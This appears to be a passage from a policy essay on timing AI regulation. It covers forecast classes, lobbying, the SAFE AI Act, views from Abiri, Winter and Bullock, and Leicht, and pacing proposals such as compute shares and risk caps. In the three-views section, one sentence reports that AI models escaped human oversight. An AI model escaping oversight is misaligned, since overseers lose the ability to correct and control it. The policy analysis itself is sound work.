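Han concludes that effective AI governance requires clearly understanding how long a race will last. Regulation based on that idea depends on five premises.

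**The regulator can tell a short wait from a long one.** The record of expert forecasts gives reason to doubt this, but the regulator only needs to sort waits into two classes, short and long. A forecast that is three years off does no harm if the predicted and actual dates fall in the same class. In the race model's example, the regulator only had to judge whether the chance of a short race was above about a third, which is much easier than naming a year.

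How much this helps depends on where the line between the classes falls. The line is decades or centuries away with the model's own numbers, so nearly every capability anyone wants to regulate counts as short, and the classes don't help distinguish among them. If the line is at five years, many capabilities are close to it.

A regulator can also revise a class when the evidence changes, but the revision is useful only if it comes at least one lead time before the capability arrives. The survey on AI solving a major mathematical problem gave a median date of about 2054. AI apparently solved one 21 months after the survey, which is less time than any part of the AI Act took.

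**The regulator knows the risk and the speed gained by cutting corners.** The policy implied by the race model is sensitive to both, and early data on them are scarce. A regulator can start collecting data now. Companies already know how much time their safety tests take, and requiring them to report it would add little work. But no company knows the risk of disaster, and voluntary agreements would help only with harm that falls on the companies themselves. This premise is probably the weakest of the five, and better forecasts of dates would not strengthen it.

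**It can act before the capability arrives.** The design reserves the strictest rules for the capabilities expected soonest, which leaves the least time to write those rules. If "soon" means within three years, a new law that took as long as the fastest part of the AI Act would always come too late.

Regulators can act much faster with existing powers. Italy's data protection authority used an existing privacy law to block ChatGPT four months after its launch. In early December 2026, a White House body called the SI Force gave leading AI developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, long before the other measures began. So the premise can hold if the regulator writes both versions of the rule in advance and the classification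 only decides which one applies, though the work on the other version may be wasted.

**Its classification doesn't change behaviour or invite lobbying.** Developers would have a reason to forecast late dates. With two classes, strict or loose rules apply depending on which side of a line the forecast falls, so developers gain most from lobbying over borderline cases. Companies do try to shape rules this important. In October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today.

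Politics can also reverse the classification. In the race model, a short race is a reason for rules, but Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes governments and companies concluding that a close race with China leaves no time for rules. He answers that leads in AI don't last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In the race model, though, a short-lived lead makes the winner's prize small compared with ordinary revenue. The cutoff for a long race then comes sooner, so leaving teams alone is better in more races under the model. Abiri can still defend strict rules, because he is concerned with harm to the public, which the model leaves out.

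Every design attracts lobbying, including fixed dates. Independent forecasters could reduce it by setting the class from published evidence. Duties that rise gradually as the median date approaches would also help, because a company would then gain little by shifting a forecast a few months.

**One class may not fit the whole application.** Driverless taxis reached Phoenix years ago and still haven't reached London, and agents can finish a long task half the time well before they can do it reliably. A regulator can split the application and give each part its own class, much as the AI Act sets separate dates for standalone systems and for AI inside regulated products. But each split adds another forecast and another boundary to dispute, and weakens the argument that only two classes are needed.

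Splitting also fails for general-purpose models, because a single release can advance hundreds of applications. The regulator would have to classify the model by its most dangerous use or regulate only its uses. European legislators began with the uses and had to add rules for the models partway through the legislative process.

A regulator can avoid most of these difficulties by using the expected duration to decide when to start preparing and how much to spend on speed, and basing the strictness of the rule on evidence about harm. A wrong forecast then means drafting too early or some months of delay, but it does not make the rule too strict or too lax.

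### Three views on timing

Much of the disagreement about when to regulate AI is about the costs *a* and *l*, and about whether anyone should accept the arrival date as given, though it often seems to be about forecasts.

Supporters of immediate binding rules think that acting too late would do far more harm than acting too early. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked US Senate leaders for government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. The signatories pointed to AI models that had escaped human oversight that summer, and argued that voluntary disclosure lets companies decide what to reveal. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act make a similar case in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety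 Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and say that states could adopt stronger protections.

Abiri adds that *a* is smaller than companies claim, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The history of California's quotas gives his argument less support. The quotas may have helped, but they don't show that early rules are cheap.

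Others would hold back on strict rules and prepare for several futures. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect the benefits of very advanced AI to outweigh its risks, but think it is deeply uncertain how and when it will arrive. They argue that building a capable regulator takes a long time, so a government that waits for certainty will have nobody able to act. The measures they recommend now include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models before release, and legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and the cost to fall on taxpayers.

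In the formula, this programme lowers *a* and shortens the lead time, so it makes sense on almost any arrival distribution. Depending on its design, the burden may not stay negligible, since a compulsory test before release can delay a product. The programme also puts off the hardest decision, because somebody will still have to judge that the time for strict rules has come, and a legislature may then need years to agree.

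Leicht also wants to wait, but for a different reason. He doubts that anyone knows enough about the form advanced AI will take to write comprehensive rules. He compares early regulators to the British at Singapore in the Second World War, whose guns covered the sea while the Japanese army came overland. He supports transparency rules in the meantime, but warns that small remedies attract little political support when the stated problem is enormous.

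A third group would regulate the pace itself, which turns the arrival date from something to predict into something to choose. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. AI Futures Project then sketched four ways to do it within the United States:

- Stop work on more capable models for a time, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
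- Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish.
- Let companies use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Cap the risk that each company may run, with outside assessors estimating it.

The SAFE AI Act is the first American bill to include such a power. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

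The nine-month rule needs no forecast because its strictness adjusts to the actual speed of AI progress. Duration-contingent regulation tries to achieve the same adjustment by prediction. If agents' time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model has less than a fifth of the newest model's horizon, and the rule slows research a good deal. If they double every seven months, the older model has about two fifths. If progress stopped, the rule would have almost no effect. AI Futures Project notes that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule, since on their view it would rarely constrain research.

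The other options depend more on judgement. AI Futures Project prefers the cap on risk in principle, and suggests a limit of around 1% a month on the chance of a catastrophe that humanity could not reverse. It concedes that this is enormously higher than the American aviation standard, which allows a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Assessors would have to estimate the risk of systems that don't exist yet. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a firm it disliked. A minimum share of computing power is harder to abuse because it treats every company alike, but it gains time mostly early on, when AI is less capable and the extra time is worth less.

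Pacing also delays a capability's benefits, which the formula does not include. A national limit applies only to companies within that government's reach. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. That holds only as long as the Chinese companies are behind.
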